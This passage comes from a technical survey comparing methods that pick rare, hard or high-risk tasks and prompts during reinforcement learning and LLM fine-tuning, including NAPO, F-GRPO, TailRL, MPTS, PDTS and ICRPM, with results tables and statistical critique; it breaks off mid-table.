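In a smaller study of Prompt-GDRO, accuracy on the worst group of mathematics problems rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. Both methods can detect that a prompt is hard for the current model, but not that it is of a rare kind, so a prompt on a rare topic but of ordinary difficulty ends up in a bin with thousands of common prompts.

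Pang and colleagues train on only two prompts, one that the model solves about once in eight attempts and one that it fails about once in eight. Training on this pair gave a pass@8 of 22.2% on the AIME 2025 competition, compared with 16.8% for two prompts chosen for their varying accuracy. But the hard prompt came from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. Unless the test left that problem out, it could account for up to 3.3 points of the 5.4-point difference.

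### How unsolved prompts become solved

Prompts that a model has never solved all have a success rate of zero, so success rates can't rank them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, looked for a signal in the wrong answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for ten updates on the same 1,024 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and compared the prompts it later solved with those it didn't.

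In wrong answers to soon-to-be-solved prompts, the model was more uncertain about the next word near the beginning, while answers to the other prompts settled early on one continuation. To measure this, Zhu, Liu and colleagues convert the uncertainty at each position into an effective number of options, then divide the average over the first 20% of the answer by the average over the whole answer. The calculation uses probabilities that training already produces and adds about 0.03% to the time per update.

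They also restarted training twice from the same point, changing only the random choice of answers. The run with more early uncertainty went on to solve 120 previously unsolved prompts, compared with 118 in the other run. They present this as evidence that the measure can identify promising batches. However, the same run also stopped solving 116 prompts that had been solved before, compared with 103 in the other, so its net gain was only 4 prompts, compared with 15.

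Many of these changes could be luck. A prompt counts as solved if at least one of 64 answers is correct. If the model's success rate on a prompt stays at 1%, that happens 47% of the time, so the prompt can go from unsolved to solved even though the model hasn't improved. The measure ranks wrong answers, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular prompt will soon be solved. Zhu, Liu and colleagues say that their batch statistics are not calibrated predictors of success.

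Their training method, NAPO, uses this ranking only when every answer in a group is wrong. The wrong answer with the most early uncertainty gets an advantage of −1, the one with the least gets 0, and the rest fall in between. The reasoning is that a penalty can redirect the model more easily where it is uncertain.

| Test | Starting model, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | NAPO, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@1 | NAPO, pass@1 |
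|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 71.4% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 13.4% | 13.5% |

Pass@256 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 256 answers, and pass@1 is the average success rate. The gains on the two AIME tests are three and two problems out of 30. A control that gave every answer in an all-wrong group the same small penalty provides better evidence for the ranking. NAPO's pass@256 was higher than the control's on all four tests, by 17.5 points on AIME 2024. With a Llama model, the results were mixed, and NAPO did worse than GRPO on AIME 2025.

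### Rare correct answers

Training can also make a model worse at producing unusual correct answers to prompts it often solves. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update overlooks them. Let p be the success rate and τ the probability of a rare type of correct answer. A group of N is mixed but contains no answer of that type with probability

(1 − τ)ᴺ − (p − τ)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

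For p = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the probability that a group gives a training signal but misses the rare answer is 45% with two answers, 71% with four, 66% with eight and 19% with 32. Very small groups often give no signal, and large groups usually include the rare answer, so the risk is highest at the intermediate sizes that developers commonly use.

An overlooked answer loses probability because the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Suppose a common correct answer has a probability of 45%, a rare correct answer 5% and wrong answers 50%. If an update makes the common answer 1.8 times as likely relative to each of the others, the success rate rises from 50% to 63%, but the probability of the rare correct answer falls to 3.7%.

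F-GRPO multiplies each prompt's advantages by (1 − p̂)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. This reduces the weight of a prompt with seven correct answers out of eight by 65%, and the weight of a prompt with one correct answer by 6%. The table shows averages over six mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Answers per prompt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
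| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO raised pass@256 by 6.2 points over GRPO with the same number of answers, and matched GRPO when GRPO used four times as many. This gain mainly restored performance lost during GRPO training, since the model's pass@256 was already 70.5% before training. F-GRPO also improved pass@256 in all nine combinations of three models and three algorithms.

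A higher pass@256 doesn't prove that rare correct answers survived, because it can also rise when the model solves more hard problems at least once. In support of that explanation, F-GRPO raised pass@256 even on a maze test that accepts only one path per maze, so there were no alternative correct answers to lose. There is more direct evidence that F-GRPO preserves rare answers better than GRPO does. On a fixed set of correct answers that the original model rarely gave, F-GRPO reduced log-probability by 0.46, compared with 0.68 for GRPO. That comparison requires a list of known answers. During training, F-GRPO uses only the share of correct answers in the group, and Plyusov and colleagues acknowledge that it can't identify which correct answers are missing.

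In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) consider rewards that take many values, where the rare event is an unusually good answer. For rewards between 0 and 1, average-return training maximises the area under the curve of P(reward > t) across thresholds t. Their method, TailRL, maximises the area under log P(reward > t) instead. This weights each threshold by 1/P(reward > t), so thresholds that the model seldom exceeds get more weight.

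At each reward threshold, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the answers in a group that exceed it. Suppose a group contains four programs with rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two middle programs share the credit for thresholds up to 0.5 with the best program and get 0.17 each, while the best program gets 0.67 in total. The average credit is 0.25, so the update makes the middle programs less probable. Average-return training would leave them alone because their rewards equal the group's mean of 0.5.

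This matters when a safe, mediocre answer is easy to find. In one experiment, a small model had to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. The reward was the speed-up, or 0 if the program gave wrong results. At first, only 2.1% of its rewrites were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input, which is always correct and earns a reward of 1. TailRL's programs were correct less often, but its average reward reached 2.92, so GRPO and RLOO fell short even on average return. On test programs, TailRL's best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

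When the reward is only 0 or 1, TailRL no longer distinguishes between correct answers. For groups with both correct and wrong answers, it gives the same advantages, up to a constant factor, as Heckel and colleagues' weighting by 1 − p̂, so it favours hard prompts. Groups with only wrong answers still provide no learning signal, because TailRL can reinforce an excellent answer only after the model has produced one.

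The experiments on Prompt-GDRO, Rollout-GDRO, F-GRPO, TailRL and NAPO don't vary how often different kinds of prompt occur. Ramasubramanian and colleagues come closest to a controlled test of rarity with a maze experiment that varies the model's initial chance of finding a shortest path from about 1% down to 0.01%. TailRL's advantage over GRPO was largest at the low end of that range. The experiment varies difficulty but keeps the mix of mazes the same, so it can't show whether TailRL would help with a kind of prompt that makes up a thousandth of the training set.

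## Predicting a task's risk before running it

Nearly every selection method so far has to run the agent on a task before scoring it. To fill a batch with B tasks from the worst fraction α, a developer has to run the agent on about B/α tasks and discard all but B of them. At α = 0.1, a batch of 20 requires running 200 tasks and discarding 180. In meta-reinforcement learning, each run can take many episodes. If the agent practises for 20 episodes on each task before its evaluation, as in some of the tests below, the discarded tasks use 3,600 practice episodes per update.

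An approach that requires fewer agent runs is to train a small model on past results to predict which tasks the agent will fail. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPTS, a method based on this idea that runs the agent only on the tasks it selects.

### How MPTS chooses a batch

Each round has five steps:

1. Record the parameters c of every task in the last batch, together with the agent's measured loss ℓ, which in reinforcement learning is the negative of the return. Call this set of pairs Hₜ.
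2. Train the predictor on Hₜ. An encoder network compresses the pairs into a probability distribution over a short vector u. A decoder network takes u and the parameters of any task and predicts the loss.
3. Draw a pool of N candidate tasks from φ, where N is larger than the batch size B.
4. For each candidate, draw several values of u and predict the loss under each. Let m(c) be the mean of these predictions and s(c) their standard deviation.
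5. Give each candidate the score γ₀m(c) + γ₁s(c), and train the agent on the B candidates with the highest scores.

The vector u summarises what the agent currently does well and badly. To train both networks, MPTS maximises

Σ log p(ℓ | c, u) − β·D(q(u | Hₜ) ‖ q(u | Hₜ₋₁)),

averaged over u, where q is the encoder's distribution and D is the KL divergence. The first term favours accurate predictions. The second keeps the new summary close to the previous one, so some information from earlier batches survives.

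Including the standard deviation raises the scores of tasks whose loss is hard to predict. Suppose the batch has room for two tasks and both γ's are 1. Candidates A, B and C have predicted losses of 8, 7 and 5, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Their scores are 8.5, 7.5 and 8, so MPTS selects A and C, although B has a higher predicted loss than C.

In reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues choose only half of each batch this way, because training only on the highest-scoring tasks can be unstable. For a batch of 20, they draw 30 candidates, keep 10 at random, and add the 10 with the highest scores among the other 20. Even with perfect predictions and no weight on uncertainty, tasks from the harder half of the distribution and tasks from the worst 10% would both appear only 1.5 times as often as under random sampling. This is much milder than training on the worst 10% alone.

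### What the ranking theorem assumes

MPTS learns from losses measured before an update and uses them to choose tasks for the updated agent. This works only if the update mostly preserves the tasks' ranking by loss, and Wang and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does.

Let η be the learning rate and M the length of the gradient, so one update moves the agent's parameters by ηM. If no task's loss can change by more than G per unit of movement, the gap between two losses can change by at most 2GηM. Two tasks can therefore swap places only if the gap between them was smaller than that. For K tasks whose closest losses differ by δ, the whole order survives with probability at least 1 − ξ if

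η ≤ δ / [2GM + √(8σ²G² ln(K(K − 1)/(2ξ)))].

The square root accounts for gradient noise of scale σ. The theorem assumes this noise is sub-Gaussian, meaning its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Heavy-tailed rewards could violate this assumption.

The condition becomes very strict for large pools. If K losses are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest gap averages 1/(K² − 1), which is 0.0025 for 20 tasks and 0.0000006 for 1,280. Most swaps in rank between tasks this close would do no harm, because the selection changes only when a selected task swaps with an unselected one.

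A second theorem shows that training still converges if the learning rate shrinks towards zero and near-ties between tasks are rare. Sparse rewards can violate the assumption about ties, because an agent that fails completely on many tasks has the same loss on all of them.

Both theorems concern the true losses. They don't show that the predictor ranks the tasks correctly, which only measurements can settle.

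### How accurate the predictions are

The simplest test is a regression problem. Each task is a sine curve with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5 and a phase between 0 and π, and the learner must reproduce the curve from a few points. The correlation between predicted and measured loss fell during training but stayed between 0.4 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that the selected tasks become more alike as the learner converges, giving the predictor less varied data. On a simulated robot arm the correlation stayed near 0.4, and in lunar lander it rose above 0.6 before settling near 0.3.

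A correlation of 0.4 between predicted and true losses can be enough to make a predictor useful. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, selecting the half of the tasks with the highest predictions gives an average true loss 0.8r standard deviations above the mean. Selecting by exact measurement gives 0.8, so the predictor achieves a fraction r of the benefit without any extra runs. It can also search a larger pool. With r = 0.4 and a pool 64 times the batch size, the selected tasks would average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, compared with 0.8 for exact measurement of a pool twice the batch size.

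The regression correlations cover only tasks that MPTS selected. This probably makes the predictor look worse than it is, because the selected tasks differ less from one another than tasks in general do. The correlations also miss any dangerous task with a low predicted loss, because the agent never ran it.

The savings are smaller than the example with 180 wasted runs suggests, because measured selection in these experiments ran only twice as many tasks as it needed and discarded the easier half. In the regression test, measured selection added 50% to the running time of random sampling, while MPTS added 14%. In an image classification test, they added 33% and 1%, and measured selection also needed 61% more memory. In that test, MPTS raised accuracy on the worst 10% of tasks by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points over random sampling, depending on the dataset.

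### Results on the worst tasks

Wang and colleagues tested MPTS on five sets of MuJoCo tasks. The agent had to adapt to a new target speed, body mass or goal position after a little practice. They report that MPTS improved the mean return on the worst 10% of tasks by more than 20% over random sampling on all five sets.

*Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (Wen, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with overlapping authorship, repeated three of the five sets with ten runs each and found smaller gains. MPTS improved the worst-10% return by 12% for a cheetah with varying target speeds and by 18% for a two-legged walker. For an arm reaching towards varying positions, it did slightly worse than random sampling, at −33.2 against −31.1. Both this difference and the walker's gain are well within the spread between runs. The walker's returns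 are also close to zero, so percentages are a poor measure of its improvement.

### Larger pools and more varied batches

Enlarging the pool can worsen results, even though prediction takes very little compute and a much larger pool seems an easy way to find harder tasks. *Fast and Robust* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MPTS collapsed on the walker when the pool was enlarged to eight times the batch without mixing in random tasks. A pool of this size also gave worse results than a smaller one in the regression test.

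This happens because the highest scores in a large pool tend to belong to nearly identical tasks. Suppose predicted loss has a single peak, and the tasks closest to it make up 5% of the distribution. A pool of 30 contains one or two of these tasks on average, so a batch of 20 must include others. A pool of 1,280 contains about 64, so the whole batch will come from that 5% and the agent will get no practice on other tasks. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that the probability that every selected task lies near the peak approaches 1 as the pool grows.

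Their method, PDTS, scores whole batches instead of single tasks. It looks for the batch that maximises

Σ ℓ̂(c) + γ·S,

where ℓ̂(c) is the predicted loss and S measures how different the tasks in the batch are. One choice for S is the sum of squared distances between the parameters of every pair. Suppose a batch of two has three candidates, at positions 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, with predicted losses of 10, 9 and 7. Without S, the first two win with a total of 19. With γ = 5, they score 19.05, while the tasks at 1.0 and 0.2 score 17 + 5 × 0.64 = 20.2 and replace them. Finding the best batch exactly is computationally hard, so PDTS uses an approximate search.

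This choice of S doesn't necessarily spread a batch evenly. On a line, the sum of squared distances is largest when half the tasks lie at each end of the range. That would suit the point-mass room, where the risky doors lie at both ends, but not a problem whose hard tasks lie in the middle.

PDTS also uses posterior sampling instead of the score that adds mean and standard deviation. It draws a single value of u per round and uses the losses predicted under that value. A task whose predicted loss varies a lot with u will sometimes get a high prediction by chance, so the agent still tries uncertain tasks. This method needs one prediction per candidate and no separate weight for uncertainty.

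These changes let Qu and colleagues use a pool 64 times the size of the batch. The table shows the mean return on the worst 5% of tasks, with standard errors. All four methods use the meta-learning algorithm PEARL. RoML is Greenberg and colleagues' sampler based on the cross-entropy method.

| Method | Cheetah, varying body | Cheetah, varying mass |
|---|---|---|
| PEARL with random tasks | 847 ± 42 | 1118 ± 51 |
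| With RoML | 855 ± 35 | 1197 ± 59 |
| With MPTS | 945 ± 26 | 1209 ± 45 |
| With PDTS | 993 ± 26 | 1296 ± 41 |

PDTS clearly beat RoML when the body varied. When the mass varied, its lead over RoML was about 1.4 standard errors, and MPTS and RoML performed almost equally well. In other tests, PDTS beat random sampling by at least 8% on the worst 10% of tasks for three simulated robots and landers. On one of them, it reached random sampling's best average return 2.4 times as fast.

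A larger pool also moves PDTS's objective towards maximising the minimum return, which is unsuitable when some bad outcomes are unavoidable. Choosing one task in 64 corresponds to a tail fraction of about 1.6%, and Qu and colleagues describe the result as nearly worst-case optimisation.

### Predictions that lag behind the agent

Wen and colleagues criticise the predictor in MPTS for describing the agent as it was before its latest update. Suppose the agent has a loss of 10 on task A and 9 on task B. An update based mostly on A might lower A's loss to 8 and raise B's to 9.2. A predictor trained on the earlier results would still rank A first, although B now has the higher loss.

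To bound the error, let ℓₜ be the true loss before the update, ℓₜ₊₁ the true loss after it, and ℓ̂ₜ the prediction. For any task,

|ℓ̂ₜ − ℓₜ₊₁| ≤ |ℓ̂ₜ − ℓₜ| + |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₊₁|.

The first part is ordinary prediction error. Its average square is at most ε₁ + ε₂, where ε₁ is the error of the best predictor the network could represent and ε₂ comes from learning from only B examples. The second part comes from the lag. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the agent's parameters, and no task's gradient is longer than G, one update changes the loss by at most LηG. Since an average error never exceeds the root of the average squared error, with high probability

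E|ℓ̂ₜ − ℓₜ₊₁| ≤ √(ε₁ + ε₂) + LηG.

More data per batch shrinks ε₂ but leaves the lag term unchanged.

The bound shows where the error comes from but doesn't give a useful estimate of its size. One component of ε₂ is 2M²√(ln(2/δ)/(2B)), where M is now the largest possible loss and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With losses between 0 and 1, a batch of 20 and δ = 0.05, this component alone allows an average error of 0.78. The proof also assumes that the batch is a random sample from φ, whereas MPTS selects harder tasks.

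Wen and colleagues' remedy is ICRPM, a transformer that predicts a candidate task's loss after the agent's next update by comparing the task with those in the latest batch. It learns from pairs of consecutive batches separated by an update, using the tasks and losses in the first batch to predict the losses in the second. Past training already contains these pairs, so this requires no extra runs. ICRPM trains on the three most recent pairs and gives older ones slightly less weight.

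In the ideal case, this removes the part of the lag that grows in proportion to η. If ICRPM comes within ε of the loss that a straight-line extrapolation would give, and the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most b, the average error is at most ε + bη²G²/2. Halving the learning rate would halve the old lag term but quarter the new one. However, this improvement depends on ε being small, and Wen and colleagues warn that predictions may be less reliable after abrupt updates, with noisy rewards, or for tasks that recent batches cover poorly.

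The table gives the mean return on the worst 10% of tasks over ten runs, with standard errors. Measured selection again runs twice as many tasks as it needs and trains on the worse half.

| Method | Cheetah, target speed | Walker, target speed | Arm, target position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | −209.9 ± 7.6 | −34.2 ± 20.7 | −31.1 ± 5.4 |
| Measured selection | −195.5 ± 8.4 | −26.0 ± 14.7 | −26.5 ± 5.6 |
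| MPTS | −184.0 ± 8.3 | −27.9 ± 19.1 | −33.2 ± 8.0 |
| ICRPM | −180.2 ± 6.4 | −1.5 ± 7.2 | −27.8 ± 3.8 |

The largest gain over MPTS is on the walker, from −27.9 to −1.5, but because MPTS varied so much between runs, this is only about 1.3 standard errors. On the arm, measured selection stayed slightly ahead of ICRPM. The strongest evidence for looking ahead comes from lunar lander, where ICRPM scored 265.8 and MPTS 251.8, a difference of about three standard errors. (Measured selection did far worse there than random sampling, for reasons that the next section examines.)

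Further tests in lunar lander support the explanation. MPTS still did worse than ICRPM when given the same three batches of history, and a version of ICRPM with a simpler network still beat MPTS. On the walker, ICRPM took 8% longer than random sampling, MPTS 7% longer and measured selection 34% longer.

### Predicting the difficulty of prompts

The same predictor can be used to find prompts of intermediate difficulty instead of those with the highest risk. Wen and colleagues did this when training a 4-billion-parameter language model with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They aimed for prompts with a success rate near a chosen middle value, typically about 50%, so that fewer groups of answers would be all right or all wrong. They used the model's internal representation of each prompt as the task parameters.

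ICRPM averaged 65.4% accuracy over two sets of test puzzles, compared with 62.5% for uniform sampling. GRESO, another prompt-selection method, reached 63.8% but took about 60% longer. MoPPS, which estimates a separate success rate for each prompt, reached 63.4%. PCL, an earlier method that also trains a network to predict difficulty, scored 61.9%, below uniform sampling. Wen and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain.

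MoPPS estimates each prompt's difficulty separately, so it has little information about a rare prompt that the model has not yet attempted. ICRPM can use results from similar prompts, provided that prompts with similar representations are similarly difficult.

### Risk in regions the agent seldom visits

Like SFL, all three predictive methods can select only tasks that appear in a random sample from φ. Suppose a family of tasks has a total probability of 0.0001, and a training run has 500 updates with 20 tasks each. Random sampling would train on the family about once. If each update chose its tasks from a pool of 30 candidates, the pools would contain about 1.5 members of the family over the whole run, so even a perfect predictor could add almost nothing. With pools of 1,280, the size PDTS would use, they would contain about 64. For very rare tasks, the size of the pool can matter more than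 the accuracy of the predictor. Developers could also draw candidates from a wider distribution than φ, since an unused candidate takes so little computation, but then the selection would no longer approximate the worst fraction of tasks under φ.

A rare task that enters the pool still needs a high score to be selected, and the predictor has learned mostly from tasks selected earlier. If the predictor wrongly assigns a low loss to some region, the agent seldom runs tasks there, so there are few results to correct the mistake. MPTS protects against this by choosing half of each batch at random, but those tasks come from a rare region only as often as tasks drawn from φ do. PDTS relies on varied batches and posterior sampling. ICRPM, as Wen and colleagues describe it for robots, ranks candidates by predicted loss alone, without the uncertainty bonus.

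That bonus helps only if uncertainty is high where data are missing. Training MPTS does not guarantee this, since different values of u can all lead to the same wrong prediction far from any measured task. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty normally grows with distance from the data, would be a natural alternative. Wang and colleagues decided against it because it becomes slow with many data points and scales poorly to tasks with many parameters.

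All three methods also assume that tasks with similar parameters have similar losses. This seems reasonable for the point-mass room. Under the Cauchy distribution, about four doors in a random batch of 20 lie more than three scale units from the centre, and the results from one distant door are a good guide to those from its neighbours. The assumption would fail in Chan and colleagues' gridworld if the parameters were only the map number and target number, because success on one map is a poor predictor of success on another. In Mead and colleagues' mazes, a small change in a door's position can require a new skill.

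The published tests can't show how much these problems matter, because their robot tasks are drawn uniformly from narrow ranges, such as target speeds from 0 to 2 and masses from 0.75 to 1.25. As in the tests of RoML, hard tasks are no rarer than easy ones, so every random batch is likely to include some. In lunar lander, Wang and colleagues and Qu and colleagues also tested engine strengths outside the training range, and their agents held up better than the alternatives. These results measure the agent's performance but not the predictor's accuracy, because the predictor was never used to rank such tasks. A direct test would train on a heavy-tailed distribution, run the agent on a separate sample of the distribution's rarest tasks, and report how well the predictions match the measured losses on that sample alone.

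## Impossible tasks and the cost to average performance

Methods that select tasks with low returns or high predicted losses give the agent more practice on those tasks. This helps if the agent has neglected them, but not if no agent could do better or if the agent had an unlucky trial. Even when the practice helps, the agent may get worse at all its other tasks.

### When choosing the worst tasks backfired

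In one version of lunar lander, tasks differ only in the strength of the main engine. The table gives Wen and colleagues' mean returns over ten training runs, with standard errors. Measured selection trains on the worse half of the tasks it runs.

| How the method chooses or weights tasks | Worst 50% of tasks | Worst 10% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 243.0 ± 14.2 | 185.5 ± 30.4 |
| Measured selection | 184.2 ± 25.0 | 96.8 ± 36.6 |
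| More weight on groups with high losses | 207.9 ± 18.4 | 93.7 ± 38.0 |
| Hard tasks retrieved from a memory | 258.7 ± 6.4 | 215.7 ± 17.9 |
| MPTS | 268.5 ± 3.4 | 251.8 ± 4.1 |
| ICRPM | 285.3 ± 2.6 | 265.8 ± 2.1 |

Measured selection did worse than random sampling on the tasks it was meant to improve. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern and suggest that selecting or reweighting the worst tasks does harm when those tasks are often unsolvable. They attribute MPTS's success to its bonus for uncertain tasks, which keeps it from concentrating on a few difficult ones.

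A weak enough engine would make a safe landing impossible, but the table suggests that such tasks are rare. Suppose a good landing earns about 300 points and an unsolvable task earns nothing. ICRPM's average of 265.8 on the worst 10% of tasks then means that at most 11% of those tasks, or about 1% of all tasks, are unsolvable. Training on the worse half would raise their share of training tasks to only about 2%. Unsolvable tasks could be more common only if they still earned fairly high returns. MPTS also favoured weak engines during training, and it did far better than random sampling.

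A more likely explanation is that the agent couldn't solve these tasks yet. Early in training it crashes with weak engines, and measured selection discards the easier half of the tasks, on which the agent could have learned to land. MPTS still tried all engine strengths early in training, so its agent also practised on easier tasks. The lunar lander experiments by Koprulu and colleagues, which vary gravity and wind, fit this explanation. Their cross-entropy sampler added low-return tasks to an ordinary sample instead of replacing it, and returns improved.

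The failure itself is also uncertain, because the gap of 88.7 points between random sampling and measured selection is only about 1.9 standard errors. In Wen and colleagues' four other robot environments, measured selection improved the worst-10% return.

### Training only on the hardest prompts

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tests a similar choice in language models. It divides competition mathematics problems by how often the starting model solves them in eight attempts, then trains on each part separately with GRPO. The hardest part contains the problems the model failed all eight times. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

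| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy (solved every time) | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium (solved sometimes) | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Hard (never solved) | 31.9 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

Training three models only on the hardest problems gave average scores 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points below training on all problems. Compared with the starting models, the scores changed by +1.0, −0.7 and −1.6 points, so hard-only training mostly failed to help but did no great damage. Training on medium problems gave the best scores, but beat the full set by less than one point for every model. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer there raises the average by 0.67 points.

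The paper also varies how many times the model must fail a problem for it to count as hard, which helps separate difficulty from luck. A model that solves a problem half the time will fail a single attempt 50% of the time, but will fail eight in a row only 0.4% of the time. For the larger Qwen model, the average score was 42.0 when one failure was enough, 39.2 with two, 37.7 with four and 35.5 with eight. The smaller Qwen model's scores also declined steadily, while DeepSeek's showed no clear trend. Stricter screening removed the problems that the model had failed only by chance, and these were apparently among the most useful for training.

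Few of the remaining problems were impossible, judging by a test that trained the smaller Qwen model on one problem at a time. Of ten hard problems, the model never answered three correctly during training. On the other seven, its success rate reached at least 98%. One of these started at 43%, so its screening result was probably bad luck.

However, mastering a problem didn't always make the model better at mathematics. For four of the seven problems, scores on two separate tests, AMC and MATH-500, improved. For the other three, both scores fell, in the worst case from 64% to 48% on MATH-500. In one harmful run, the model learned to state an answer to a geometry problem without any reasoning. Its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly before its accuracy on other problems declined.

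A low return can also come from a faulty reward. In one problem from the paper, the task is to find the total cost of taking nine pills a day for 14 days, when four cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7.00 each. The correct total is $574, but the answer key has 41, the cost for one day. A model that reasons correctly will always fail this problem, and extra training on it can only teach the model to make the same mistake.

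Changing the form of a hard problem can make it useful for training. The paper rewrites each problem by hiding one of the numbers in the question, supplying the original answer, and asking the model for the missing number. Training on the rewritten problems gave an average score of 36.9, compared with 31.9 for the originals. Each problem can produce several new ones, so some of the gain may come from having more data. But the result suggests that the originals contained something the model could learn, even though it earned almost no reward on them in their usual form.

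### Telling the causes apart

Three checks would help to separate the causes of a low return.

| Check | Neglect | Irreducible difficulty | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same policy again | Return stays low | Return stays low | Return recovers |
| Train a specialist on this task alone | Does much better | Does no better | Does about as well as the agent's new trials |
| Give the agent extra practice | Return improves | Return stays low | Return changes little from the new trials |

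Repeated trials are the cheapest check. Suppose average returns differ between tasks with standard deviation σ_b, while returns on a single task vary with standard deviation σ_w. If both follow normal distributions, the share of a measured shortfall that is real averages

σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²/M),

where M is the number of trials per task. If σ_w is twice σ_b, this share is 20% with one trial, 50% with four and 80% with sixteen. A task that measures 10 points below average in a single trial is then, on average, only 2 points below.

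When a task can only be passed or failed, repeated failures can't prove that success is impossible. The paper on prompt difficulty used 512 attempts per problem to identify those that the model always or never solved. But a model with a 0.5% success rate on a problem would fail all 512 attempts about 8% of the time. With eight answers per group, GRPO would still get a training signal from such a problem in about one group in 25.

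If a specialist succeeds at a task where the general agent fails, the task isn't impossible. If the specialist fails too, it may only have explored badly. The specialist's success also doesn't prove that the general agent neglected the task. In Beukman and colleagues' T-shaped maze, a specialist for the left-hand goal always succeeds, but an agent that can't see which maze it faces can only guess which way to turn.

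A direct test of the general agent is to give one copy extra practice on the doubtful task while another copy continues ordinary training for the same number of updates. Both copies should then be tested on all the tasks, because the one-problem experiments show that reward can rise on the practised task while performance falls on others.

Greenberg and colleagues needed 12 to 72 hours for each of their robot experiments, so training a specialist for every task is rarely practical. It would be feasible in this version of lunar lander, because a few dozen engine strengths would cover the whole range. Researchers could train specialists at each strength, mark the tasks that none of them solves, and then compare three versions of measured selection:

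- the original method
- the same method without the unsolvable tasks
- the original task range, but with half of each batch chosen at random

If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, removing the unsolvable tasks should restore the worst-10% return. If the agent mainly lacked practice on easier tasks, the random half should restore it. Judging by the published standard errors, it would take about 26 runs per version for an 89-point difference to reach three standard errors.

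### What gains in the tail cost

Measured selection also lowered the average return in lunar lander, so its agents lost on both measures. More often, training on difficult tasks improves the tail, and the question is what happens to the remaining tasks. The average return splits into two parts:

J = α · CVaR + (1 − α) · R,

where R is the mean return outside the worst fraction α. At α = 0.05, a gain of 100 points in the tail adds only 5 points to the average. A loss of 5.3 points on the other tasks cancels it.

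Greenberg and colleagues' sampler, RoML, improved the worst-5% return in all 18 of their comparisons on simulated robots, but it improved the mean return in only five, by at most 3%. The table shows some of the best and worst trade-offs.

| Task set and learning algorithm | Change in worst 5% | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Mass, VariBAD | +187 | +23 |
| Ant-Goal, VariBAD | +46 | +5 |
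| HalfCheetah, ten properties (b), VariBAD | +161 | −34 |
| Humanoid-Mass, VariBAD | +95 | −65 |
| HalfCheetah-Mass, PEARL | +71 | −173 |
| HalfCheetah-Body, PEARL | +8 | −218 |

The loss in average performance depends on the learning algorithm as well as the tasks. With RoML on HalfCheetah-Mass, VariBAD had a higher mean than PEARL (1581 against 1553) and a better tail (1259 against 1186), so at least part of PEARL's loss was avoidable. The 18 comparisons don't show how common trade-offs are in practice, because Greenberg and colleagues widened the cheetah's range of target speeds to increase the trade-off between tasks.

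RACGEN, the two-curriculum method of Koprulu and colleagues, did worse than other methods at some high return thresholds in lunar lander. For any threshold up to 62, it had the largest share of tasks with returns above the threshold. But other methods had larger shares for thresholds between 62 and 74 and between 82 and 100. Koprulu and colleagues think RACGEN neglected easier tasks because it spent part of its training on risky ones. Its average return wasn't necessarily lower, since it did better on most of the distribution.

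In image classification, Wang and colleagues found no trade-off between average accuracy and accuracy on the worst 10% of tasks. Their models had to sort images into five classes after seeing one example of each. On six datasets, MPTS improved both measures over random sampling, raising average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Selecting tasks by measured rather than predicted loss also improved both on all six, so the benefit doesn't depend on prediction. Average accuracy was already about 90%, so the models probably had little left to learn from easy tasks. They also had a correct label for every training image, whereas a reinforcement learning agent may get no useful reward from a hard task.

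The results varied more in control tasks. Measured selection lowered the average return on three of five sets of MuJoCo tasks. MPTS roughly matched random sampling's average on two of those three and fell slightly behind on the third, where only the target speed varied. On the Ergo-Reacher robot arm, both methods improved the average as well as the tail. Wang and colleagues suggest that MPTS gained there by exploring a wider range of tasks.

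### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Some trade-offs exist because the agent doesn't know which task it faces. Greenberg and colleagues' bridge environment, Khazad-Dum, shows how this works. Suppose that rain costs an average of 0.3 points per crossing, with an exponential distribution, and that the detour always costs 0.4. Ignoring falls from the bridge, three policies have these losses:

| Policy | Average loss | Average loss in the wettest 1% of tasks |
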